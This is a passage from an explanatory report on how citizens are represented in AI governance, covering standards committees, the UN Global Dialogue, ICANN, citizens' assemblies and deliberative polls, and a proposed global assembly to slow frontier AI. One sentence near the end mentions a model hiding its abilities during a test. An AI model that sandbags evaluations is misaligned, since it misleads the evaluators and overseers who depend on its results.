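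Rivals also watch one another. On JTC 21, experts from outside the large American companies noticed that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. Another expert discovered that colleagues from seven countries had the same manager. A committee drawn only from the large American companies would have had less reason to object in either case. But this second expert told a campaign group anonymously, which suggests that the committee offered no good way to raise the matter.

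Groups that monitor these leaders also need money and independence. The EU gives the trade union confederation ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million for work on standards of all kinds, not only AI. The grants let these groups follow technical meetings without relying on companies, but make them partly dependent on the Commission, whose supervision they might want to criticise. Rivals can also become partners if they negotiate for long enough. A group that has won a clause on children's safety may keep quiet about a copyright concession to developers, because reopening that concession could endanger the clause.

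Rival sectors therefore seem better at catching a bad paragraph than at holding anyone accountable for it later. The garment industry has shown how to do both. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement on factory safety. They had equal seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. When the unions thought two brands were failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired in time, they took the brands to arbitration, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. Neither the Partnership on AI nor JTC 21 gives a rights group similar power over a company that ignores what it agreed to in meetings.

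## Organisations that speak for citizens

The trade unions that took two clothing brands to arbitration in Bangladesh had members inside the factories. Few organisations on AI safety bodies are so directly linked to the people they speak for. None of the main bodies reserves a seat for ordinary citizens. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* reports that the only participants the UN Global Dialogue admitted from outside government were accredited organisations.

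Governments and civil society groups speak on the public's behalf. Registered non-profits hold about a fifth of the Advisory Forum's appointed seats, but that share doesn't show whether the people these groups speak for would have chosen them.

### Resembling people and acting for them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguishes standing for people from acting for them. Someone who resembles a group, for instance in age, income or origin, can stand for it as a sample stands for a population. Someone acts for a group by pursuing its interests and responding to its wishes. A former delivery rider on a standards committee may resemble riders closely but still argue for the company that now pays their salary, while a lawyer who has never worked as a rider may win riders the right to see how an app sets their pay.

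Pitkin says representatives may go against the group's wishes, but not persistently, and only with a good explanation based on the group's interests. This assumes that the group can find out what its representative did.

Michael Saward's "The Representative Claim" (2006) deals better with unelected representatives. Saward treats representation as a claim to speak for a group, which its members may accept or reject. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans although they had not asked him to. For Saward, such a claim is democratically legitimate to the extent that the people concerned accept it, provided they were free to refuse.

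Silence is hard to interpret under this test. If a group in Brussels says it speaks for people denied loans by an algorithm, most of them will never hear of the claim, so they have neither accepted nor rejected it.

### A minister, a union and a rights group

All three types of organisation that usually speak for citizens took part in a Dutch court case about SyRI. The government used this system to combine data from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Several rights groups and FNV, the largest Dutch union federation, took the state to court. In February 2020, judges in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

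The responsible minister had the widest mandate, since the government answered to a parliament that all adult citizens could vote for. The minister could also argue that taxpayers have an interest in stopping fraud. But ministers seldom resemble people on benefits, and this one was defending a system that the state used. Voters also can't easily use an election to reject a single policy. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned over a separate scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats, because voters were judging its whole record. A minister from a country without free elections has a much weaker claim to speak for citizens, but has the same standing at the UN.

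FNV's members pay dues, elect a members' parliament and can leave, so they have several ways to reject what the federation says on their behalf. Some members live on benefits, which also makes FNV more like the people affected. However, only about 15% of employees in OECD countries belong to a union, and a union may put its members' jobs ahead of the interests of people looking for work.

The rights groups had no mandate from the people SyRI flagged and did not need one, because Dutch law allows a non-profit to sue on behalf of others if its statutes cover their interests. In Pitkin's terms, they successfully acted for people on benefits. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods had also campaigned against SyRI alongside FNV in 2019, which was some sign of acceptance. Without such a sign, a group with donors but no members can show only that its donors agree with it. Such a group may still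 be the best representative available to asylum seekers, who cannot vote and rarely belong to unions.

Companies sometimes claim to speak for the users of their products. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies consult outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. Most respondents came from a paid research panel, so the study is only a rough guide to the industry. Even so, a company that sells recruitment software has much more commercial reason to listen to the employers who buy it than to the applicants they reject.

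### Consumers and workers in European standards

European standard-setting has the most formal arrangement for organisations to speak on citizens' behalf. EU Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards organisations to encourage small firms and consumer, environmental and social groups to take part. It also allows the EU to fund European organisations that represent them. ANEC speaks for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small businesses.

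To qualify for funding, the consumer organisation must be independent of industry and have a mandate from national consumer groups in at least two-thirds of member states. This meets Saward's test indirectly, since national groups accept ANEC's claim on behalf of consumers, most of whom have never heard of ANEC.

The four organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group without applying, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025). They attend the committees as observers, and their experts have equal rights in the working groups that write the drafts. Only the national standards bodies can vote. ANEC could, for example, persuade a working group to require a warning whenever an AI system assesses a job applicant, but could not vote for the resulting draft.

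A consumer group that wants to influence votes therefore has to work country by country. In February 2025 ANEC set up an AI taskforce of nine consumer professionals from eight countries, according to ETUC's June 2025 newsletter. The taskforce, paid for by a charitable fund, trains its members to join the national committees that decide how each country votes on JTC 21's drafts.

Citizens' groups have weaker rights at the international organisations, ISO and the IEC. A European group that wants to take part directly must apply separately to each committee, whose existing members vote on whether to admit it. Once admitted, it can comment on drafts but cannot vote. By ISO's own assessment, representatives of consumer interests make up less than 1% of the participants recorded in its technical bodies.

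These weaker rights affect Europe too, because JTC 21 adopts many international texts. Of the 11 documents on AI that it had published by May 2025, eight came from ISO and the IEC. ANEC and ETUC can comment when JTC 21 considers adopting such a text, but ECOS warns that their comments sometimes have limited influence. By then, experts from many countries have already settled most of the wording.

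### How ICANN gives users a vote

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has gone further than the AI bodies in giving individual users a formal role. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors online. About 158,000 people registered and 34,035 voted. Each region elected one director, although 17,745 votes came from the Asia-Pacific region and only 130 from Africa. ICANN abandoned these elections in its 2002 reforms.

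It replaced them with a system called At-Large. More than 200 local groups, such as computer clubs and consumer associations, belong to five regional organisations, which individuals can also join. Each regional organisation elects two members of a 15-person advisory committee, and a nominating committee chooses the other five. The advisory committee advises ICANN on the interests of individual users, and ICANN pays for its members to travel to meetings.

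The At-Large community also chooses one of the board's 16 voting directors. Since 2016 its committee has been one of five groups that can act together to reject ICANN's budget or remove its board. Users therefore have a small share in decisions as well as a right to comment. Governments' advice carries more weight, though, because the board needs a 60% vote to reject unanimous advice from ICANN's government committee.

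The layers solved the problem of a handful of voters electing a director, but they put more steps between users and their representatives. Someone who registers a domain name for a bakery is unlikely to know that At-Large exists, so participants tend to be people already interested in internet policy. In 2017 the consultancy ITEMS International, which reviewed At-Large for ICANN, raised concerns about a small group of long-serving volunteers in its leadership. ITEMS proposed giving individual members a more direct role, but the At-Large committee opposed the plan.

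### More than 1,500 submissions to the UN

The UN Global Dialogue has no equivalent of At-Large, but individuals could write to it. The co-chairs requested contributions in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. People who represented no organisation could use the submission form in April, but they could not attend the Dialogue in July.

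According to Aneja and Gupta, civil society sent more submissions than any other group, and over half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. These regions usually have a much smaller share in debates about AI. But they are home to more than three-quarters of the world's people, so a share only slightly above half would still underrepresent them.

Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A copy of the form completed by the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, shows that respondents could choose up to four of seven themes and were not asked to rank them. "First" therefore probably means the theme that a group chose most often, and a government could have chosen both safety and capacity.

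The difference still matters because both governments and civil society groups say they speak for the public. A finance ministry may worry that its country will have to buy every AI system from abroad, while a consumer group in the same country sees people losing money to AI-generated scams. Both concerns are legitimate. It would help to know how African and Asian civil society groups answered. If they also put safety first, the disagreement would be between governments and organisations in their own countries, not simply between poor and rich countries.

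The submissions are a poor substitute for a survey. People chose whether to respond, and a large organisation could produce several 300-word answers more easily than a parent with two jobs. An online form was also of little use to the 2.2 billion people who, according to ITU, are not yet online. ITU describes continuing the process as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for it, although the others may not have mentioned it.

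The four areas of convergence that López and Tammsaar later published emphasised capacity, which made them closer to the governments' priorities. This does not show that the co-chairs ignored everyone else, since they also had two days of discussion to summarise, but civil society evidently did not control the outcome even though it made more submissions.

### What 32 organisations asked for

On 16 April, while the consultation was under way, 32 organisations sent the co-chairs a letter, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with more specific demands about who should be able to speak. The signatories included Access Now, Article 19, Global Partners Digital and smaller groups from countries such as Bangladesh, Gambia and South Africa. They argued that governments had already promised meaningful participation in earlier UN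 agreements, so they asked only for practical steps to deliver it.

The most ambitious request was for a civil society liaison, someone from outside government who would have helped the co-chairs before, during and after the meeting and might have helped draft their summary. The signatories also wanted non-governmental participants to have at least half of the rotating speaking time.

| Request in the April letter | What happened |
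|---|---|
| A civil society liaison to the co-chairs | The UN named four thematic co-leads from outside government, but they did not represent civil society as a whole |
| At least half the speaking time for non-governmental participants | Not met in the plenaries on the first morning, which gave governments two hours and others one |
| Direct exchanges between governments and others | Limited, according to civil society coalitions |
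| Help with travel | Partly met, through a scheme that relied on voluntary contributions |
| Consultations online and in different regions | Met |
| Published explanations of how contributions were used | ITU published the groups' overall priorities, but participants were still asking for more transparency straight after the meeting |

The plenary times come from the United Nations programme for 6 July. The thematic sessions mixed governments with other speakers, so the imbalance may have been smaller over the two days as a whole. One of the signatories also had a prominent slot. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote at a multi-stakeholder plenary on 7 July, according to APC (2026).

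CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part. If they had shared the hour on the first morning equally, each would have had less than four seconds. A few organisations therefore had to speak for the rest, so it matters how the organisers choose them and whether the others can object.

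The letter demanded half the time for all non-governmental participants, so rights groups would have had to share that half with developers and other companies. The Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, asked the UN to distinguish civil society from other non-state participants because these groups do not have equal power or access. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wanted industry and other stakeholders to take part "on equal footing with governments". A rule that divides time only between governments and everyone else would meet much of CCIA's request but could fail to address the Alliance's concern.

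The Centre for Communication Governance suggested quotas for civil society and academic organisations, and time set aside for them to talk directly with governments. Quotas would protect smaller groups from losing their time to companies, but the UN would have to decide who counts as civil society. The Centre's own definition includes universities, which the Advisory Forum treats separately.

Five civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs but thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. They asked the organisers to confirm speakers' places clearly and to make any panel changes at least two weeks in advance. A late change can leave a small group with a wasted airfare or without time to consult the people it speaks for.

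The request for published reasons was perhaps the easiest to meet. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a gathering straight after the meeting again called for transparency about how submissions shape the agenda. Published reasons would let the organisations' supporters see what their representatives had asked for and why they failed to get it.

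### Who can afford to turn up

The UN set up a scheme to help people from developing countries attend the Geneva meeting. The co-chairs invited governments, companies and others to contribute money or pay for travel directly, according to the Centre for Communication Governance. This helps, but it makes attendance depend on donors' generosity. If an AI developer paid for a rights group's travel, the group might also find it awkward to criticise that developer in public.

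A common fund would reduce this problem if donors could not choose who received the money. The April letter cited the Internet Governance Forum's trust fund as a model, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay later proposed a similar fund for the Dialogue. But travel grants don't pay the salaries of the people who read drafts and consult members.

Language barriers exclude people before they reach a meeting. The Centre for Communication Governance notes that about 3 billion people speak none of the UN's six official languages, and it wants the UN to translate public documents into others. Machine translation has made this much cheaper, but someone still needs to check terms such as "human oversight", because a poor translation could change the legal requirement. A community group that receives documents in its own language can discuss them with its members instead of relying on the one person who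 reads English.

Remote participation avoids the flight, but time zones limit it. The multi-stakeholder plenary on 6 July began at 10:30 UTC, which was 4:30 in the morning in El Salvador, López's home country. The signatories of the April letter had asked for consultations at different times of day and for options that work on a slow connection. The UN's broadcast let people watch but not speak, and the five coalitions asked that people who could not attend or were not called on to speak have another way to contribute.

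Visas may be a bigger obstacle in 2027 because the Dialogue moves to New York. The April letter asked the UN to consider visa barriers when choosing a venue, and Bonyo told the Geneva meeting about Africans who had struggled to get there. A 1947 agreement bars the United States from impeding travel to UN headquarters by people the UN invites on official business, but in 2025 the US refused visas to Palestinian officials seeking to attend the General Assembly. A campaigner from a small organisation has far less diplomatic support than those officials had, and may miss the meeting because the embassy has no appointment before May.

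## Asking citizens directly

Most people do not belong to an organisation that the UN might admit to the 2027 Dialogue, so a body that wants their views on AI has to ask them directly. It can commission a survey, run an online vote or convene a citizens' assembly, which is a group chosen by lot (sortition) that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*.

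Some campaigners want existing bodies to add this method. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation, published recommendations in July 2026 for including both in the next UN Global Dialogue.

### From the invitation to the official reply

Suppose a government wants advice on whether employers may use AI to screen job applicants. A citizens' assembly on this question would usually go through seven steps:

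1. The government sets the question and says what it will do with the answer.
2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses or phone numbers.
3. People who are willing to serve reply with details such as their age, gender, education and region.
4. Organisers draw the members from these volunteers in a stratified lottery, which fills quotas so that the panel matches the population on those details.
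5. Members hear from experts and from people with a stake in the matter, such as employers and rejected applicants, and question them.
6. They discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, then draft recommendations and vote on them.
7. The government replies, preferably to each recommendation and with reasons.

Organisers often pay members and cover their travel and childcare, because otherwise only people with spare time and money could accept. Even so, most people ignore the invitation. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,700 people volunteered, and the lottery picked 110 of them.

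### Why volunteers skew the pool

The few people who volunteer tend to have more education, more free time and more interest in politics than those who don't. Choosing addresses at random does not correct this, because people still decide for themselves whether to reply.

Suppose organisers invite 20,000 people, of whom 40% are graduates. If 8% of the graduates and 2% of the others volunteer, the pool contains 640 graduates and 240 others. Drawing 60 members at random from this pool would give graduates about 44 seats, although 24 would match their share of the population.

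With quotas, every person invited had a 0.3% chance of a seat, because organisers invited 8,000 graduates for 24 seats and 12,000 others for 36. The quotas look unfair to graduates within the pool, where 640 graduates compete for 24 seats and 240 others compete for 36. Each graduate in the pool has a 3.75% chance of a seat, compared with 15% for each non-graduate.

Quotas also protect small groups from being left out by chance. If a group makes up 5% of the population, each randomly drawn person has a 95% chance of not belonging to it, so the probability that a panel of n people includes no one from the group is 0.95ⁿ.

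| Panel size | Average seats for the 5% group | Panels without the group | Panels without it if its members volunteer half as often as others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 12.9% | 35.4% |
| 60 | 3 | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| 150 | 7.5 | 0.05% | 2.0% |

The last column assumes a simple random draw from a large pool of volunteers. For a panel of 60 people discussing AI that screens job applicants, a one in five chance of having no wheelchair users is hard to defend. Reserving three seats for them removes that risk.

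### Filling quotas fairly

Quotas on age, gender, education and region all apply at once, so a volunteer's chance of being selected depends on who else is in the pool. Someone with a rare combination of characteristics may fit into very few of the panels that meet every quota.

A hypothetical panel has two seats, which must go to a man and a woman, one under 40 and the other over 40. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, eight younger men and eight older women. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, whereas the younger men and older women can form 64 different pairs. If the organisers choose one of the 65 valid panels at random, with equal odds, the younger woman has a 1.5% chance of serving and each younger man has a 12.3% chance.

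A weighted draw works better because it can give all 18 volunteers the same 11.1% chance of being chosen. To do this, the organisers give the unusual pair a one-in-nine chance and divide the other eight-ninths evenly among the remaining 64 pairs.

In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a method for finding such lotteries in the *Nature* paper "Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies". Their algorithm assigns probabilities to panels that meet every quota, so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the next lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and continues in the same way. Real pools seldom allow perfectly equal chances, but the algorithm gets close. On data from ten assemblies, it gave volunteers much fairer chances than an earlier method did. Organisers had already used it to select more than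 40 assemblies.

No algorithm can correct for a characteristic that organisers do not measure. A 50-year-old nurse who volunteers to discuss AI may be more worried about it, or more enthusiastic, than other nurses of the same age. Climate Assembly UK addressed a similar problem with a quota for how concerned people were about climate change. An AI assembly could set a quota for worry about AI, but it would still miss people who ignore the government's invitation because they distrust the government.

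### Surveys, online votes and deliberation

A survey measures what people currently think. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, October 2026) compared five national polls from that year. The share of American adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, though each poll used different wording. A politician could learn from these polls that most Americans were concerned about the pace of AI, but not how long a slowdown they wanted or what they would give up for it.

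Some polls mention a drawback. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is stronger evidence, though respondents did not have to choose between, say, a six-month delay and a new medicine. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, by describing polls as only a broad indicator of how the public may judge different proposals.

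On Polis, an open-source online voting platform, participants supply the options by writing short statements. They vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that all the groups support. Participants cannot reply to one another, which avoids quarrels but also means nobody has to answer an objection.

Taiwan has used such a platform to discuss subjects including whether Uber should operate in Taipei. Noema's *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving* reports that more than 80% of 26 national issues discussed there led to government action. Participants may not have caused the action, since officials may have picked issues they already planned to act on. Anyone interested could usually join, so the votes are a weaker guide to public opinion than a random sample would be.

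Deliberation requires participants to exchange reasons. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample completes a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then completes the survey again. A control group completes both surveys without deliberating, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. The poll estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject. This may differ from what the public thinks now, so a government that follows the result could surprise voters who did not take part.

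### What companies asked 503 people about AI agents

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from nationally representative samples of the United States and India took part online. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

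Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. During the discussions, they became open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

These are practical answers, and a payment company could apply the one about approval directly. But the guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will release agents. A participant who thought companies should wait for better safety tests could say so in a discussion, but the forum was not set up to measure how many people agreed.

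The companies' replies were friendly and general. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results supported the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman of Meta said technology serves people better when companies take their feedback into account. Neither named a product their company would change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* says the 2026 follow-up will produce guidelines for building safe agents, along with public reports. If the guidelines are published, outsiders could at least compare the companies' products with what participants wanted.

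A month before the industry forum, the same laboratory, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, polled citizens on proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 52 people can be wrong by about 14 points in either direction, so the Colorado results can reveal only large majorities.

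The laboratory also tried to reach lawmakers. In December 2025, it held a symposium on public attitudes to AI with partners at Stanford. According to the Hoover Institution, fifty people attended, including two members of Congress. The two members heard the public's views but did not have to act on them.

### A thousand people every two months

By the end of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, had held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Every other month, a sample designed to represent the world's population answers questions through an AI interface that also asks for reasons.

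These rounds are closer to a survey with some features of an online vote, though the project calls them deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in reply to a reader that it had "surveyed" 1,000 people for one round. Participants can agree with statements that others have written, but they don't debate them with one another at length.

The format is good for tracking attitudes over time and for noticing what experts might overlook. For example, Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people found it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and that more than one in ten would consider it themselves if the technology were advanced enough. A standards committee that dealt only with AI at work would miss this use.

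The sixth round covered AI agents and was linked to the Stanford forum, so the companies could compare views from two countries with views from about 70. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that such exercises can achieve only so much. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, describes oversight of AI as existing in principle while "usable leverage remains limited".

Companies can reach far more people on their own. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude model, in 159 countries and 70 languages, within a week. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites this as evidence that consultation on a huge scale is now feasible. But all of these people already used Claude and chose to answer, so they do not represent those who avoid AI or cannot afford it, and interviewing more users would not change that. The 503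 people in the Stanford forum are probably a better guide to the American and Indian public, though the smaller sample makes the results much less precise.

### Earlier exercises in Belgium, Taiwan and California

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April. They supported the use of AI under human control and asked for better public education about it. However, their recommendations came too late to change the text of the AI Act, which EU negotiators had agreed on in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved in March. The recommendations could still influence how governments applied the Act.

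Taiwan's government asked citizens earlier in the process. In 2024, fraudsters were using AI-generated images of celebrities in online advertisements. According to Tang, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do, then chose a statistically representative group of 447 people. They met online in groups of about ten, and a participant had to convince the rest of the group to put forward an idea.

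A Taiwanese AI model then combined the proposals from 44 groups into a package. Tang says 85% of the assembly agreed with the package and the rest said they could live with it. Legislators from several parties supported the measures, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

This is the strongest example of an AI exercise leading to legislation, since the legislature passed an anti-fraud act with new duties for advertising platforms that July. But Tang was the minister in charge and has reason to present it well. The 94% fall also has no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how much of it came from the assembly rather than from police work, the law's penalties or the platforms' own efforts. The choice was also not especially divisive, because almost nobody except fraudsters, and perhaps the platforms that sold them space, wanted the advertisements to continue.

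Most of the companies that ran early exercises were in California. Meta worked with Stanford on a series of deliberative polls that it called community forums. The first, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. The next was about AI chatbots and had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. A later forum asked nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how proactive and how human-like AI agents should be, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). A recurring finding, as Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* summarises it, is that people accept many uses of chatbots if they are properly informed.

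In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the online platform Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a model. It called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own list.

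Public input had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution published in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts. OpenAI's exercise had a similar outcome. In 2023 the company funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

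### Who has to answer

These exercises differ more in what the convener had to do afterwards than in how well they consulted people. A company can run an excellent deliberative poll and ignore the results. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about developing AI systems, most of which described consulting outsiders without giving them influence over a project's core objectives. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a Canadian essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, two contributors similarly warn that online platforms can engage people without giving them influence unless institutions commit to using the results.

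The German-speaking community of about 80,000 people in eastern Belgium put such a commitment into law in 2019. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lot for 18-month terms, selects subjects and convenes a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people for each. Politicians can propose subjects, but the Council decides which ones to take up.

When an assembly finishes, its members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister. The politicians must reply to every recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. The Council tracks progress until a later public meeting reviews what the politicians have done. Parliament can still refuse everything, but it has to do so openly and to people who know the subject well enough to recognise weak reasons.

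| Exercise | Who set the question | Legal duty to reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford industry forum, 2025 | Companies and researchers | No | General statements of support; guidelines promised after the next forum |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | A non-profit | No | Public data |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | The government | No | Recommendations that came too late to alter the AI Act |
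| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | The government | No | A law against online fraud |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | The company and a non-profit | No | An experimental model and one principle in Claude 3 |
| East Belgium's assemblies, since 2019 | The Citizens' Council | Yes | A reasoned reply to each recommendation |

Taiwan's case shows that a legal duty isn't necessary if the convener already wants to act. A duty matters more when the recommendations are unwelcome, because a promise depends on the politician's willingness to keep it. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he rejected three outright in 2020, and the law that followed weakened many others.

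The AI bodies could copy the East Belgian rule at little expense. For example, the European Commission could choose 60 EU residents by lot before it reviews the Code of Practice and promise to answer each of their recommendations in writing. It has already solved the problem of working with citizens in 24 official languages. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of sortition, counts ten European Citizens' Panels that brought together about 2,000 people from across the EU.

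### Landemore and Tang's plan for a global assembly

The most ambitious proposal would let randomly chosen citizens help set the pace of AI development worldwide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has worked on the idea since Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025) made a related case in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoping that an assembly would educate millions of people as well as advise governments. The latest version of the proposal is Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay dated 23 September 2026.

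They start from the claim that leading developers want to slow down but cannot do so alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Such statements are easy to make, but Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems similar to what their employees have.

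The next premise is that the race between companies inside the United States and the race between the United States and China reinforce each other. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down. Landemore and Tang infer that ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

They then argue that both races resemble a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only out of fear that someone else will leave. In this comparison, the stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for a temporary lead.

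Some invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of two laboratories.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

If the laboratory believes that its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is therefore better whenever p is more than two-thirds, so reassurance can change the decision. But if a lead over a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is always more than 4p. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better however much the laboratory trusts its rival.

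Reassurance is harder with more participants. With five laboratories, each relies on the other four to slow down. If one laboratory is 90% sure that each rival will do so, and the risks are independent, the chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

If the race is a stag hunt, the participants need assurance rather than coercion by a world authority. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The promised evaluators could provide the verification, but they would work by arrangement with the laboratories and apply thresholds the laboratories had set, so a rival company or government would have little reason to trust their verdict. Landemore and Tang conclude that an assembly representing the diversity of humanity, independent of both laboratories and governments, could help slow the race.

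This last step is the least certain. Both governments might dislike an assembly equally because it is independent of them. In a 105-member assembly with seats allocated by population, about 18 members would come from China and four from the United States. The US government could easily present that as a reason to disregard the assembly. A country with 1% of the world's people, such as Germany, would have no member in 35% of simple random draws. Many governments would therefore have no citizens in the assembly.

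### Can randomly chosen people judge the evidence?

Most members of such an assembly could not tell whether a model can help someone build a weapon or is hiding its abilities during a test, so they would depend on evaluators for that. But they could decide how much risk people should accept in return for the benefits, a question that technical training does not settle. For instance, if evaluators estimated that a new model carried a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe, members could decide whether faster medical research was worth that risk.

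The division is less clear in practice, because evaluators may disagree about the estimate by a factor of a hundred, and assembly members would then have to decide whom to believe. A witness who relies entirely on the evaluators is also no more credible than they are. The assembly would contribute more if it could choose the evaluators, or at least reject a threshold that a laboratory had set too low.

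Whoever selects the experts and writes the briefing material can influence the result without speaking to any members. Stanford asked organisations outside the companies to check its material, and a global assembly could let critics and developers each choose half of the witnesses. Companies and campaigners might also lobby members directly, since 105 people are few enough to contact one by one. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a forum post about a planned assembly, urged readers who became members to coordinate with experts and flag errors "on the pro-safety side".

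AI tools are a less visible way to influence the outcome. A worldwide assembly would probably use AI to translate speeches and summarise proposals, and the companies whose pace it was judging make many of the best tools. Landemore's August essay describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Human interpreters and a public record of every original statement would reduce this danger but slow the assembly down.

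### Seven weeks of meetings

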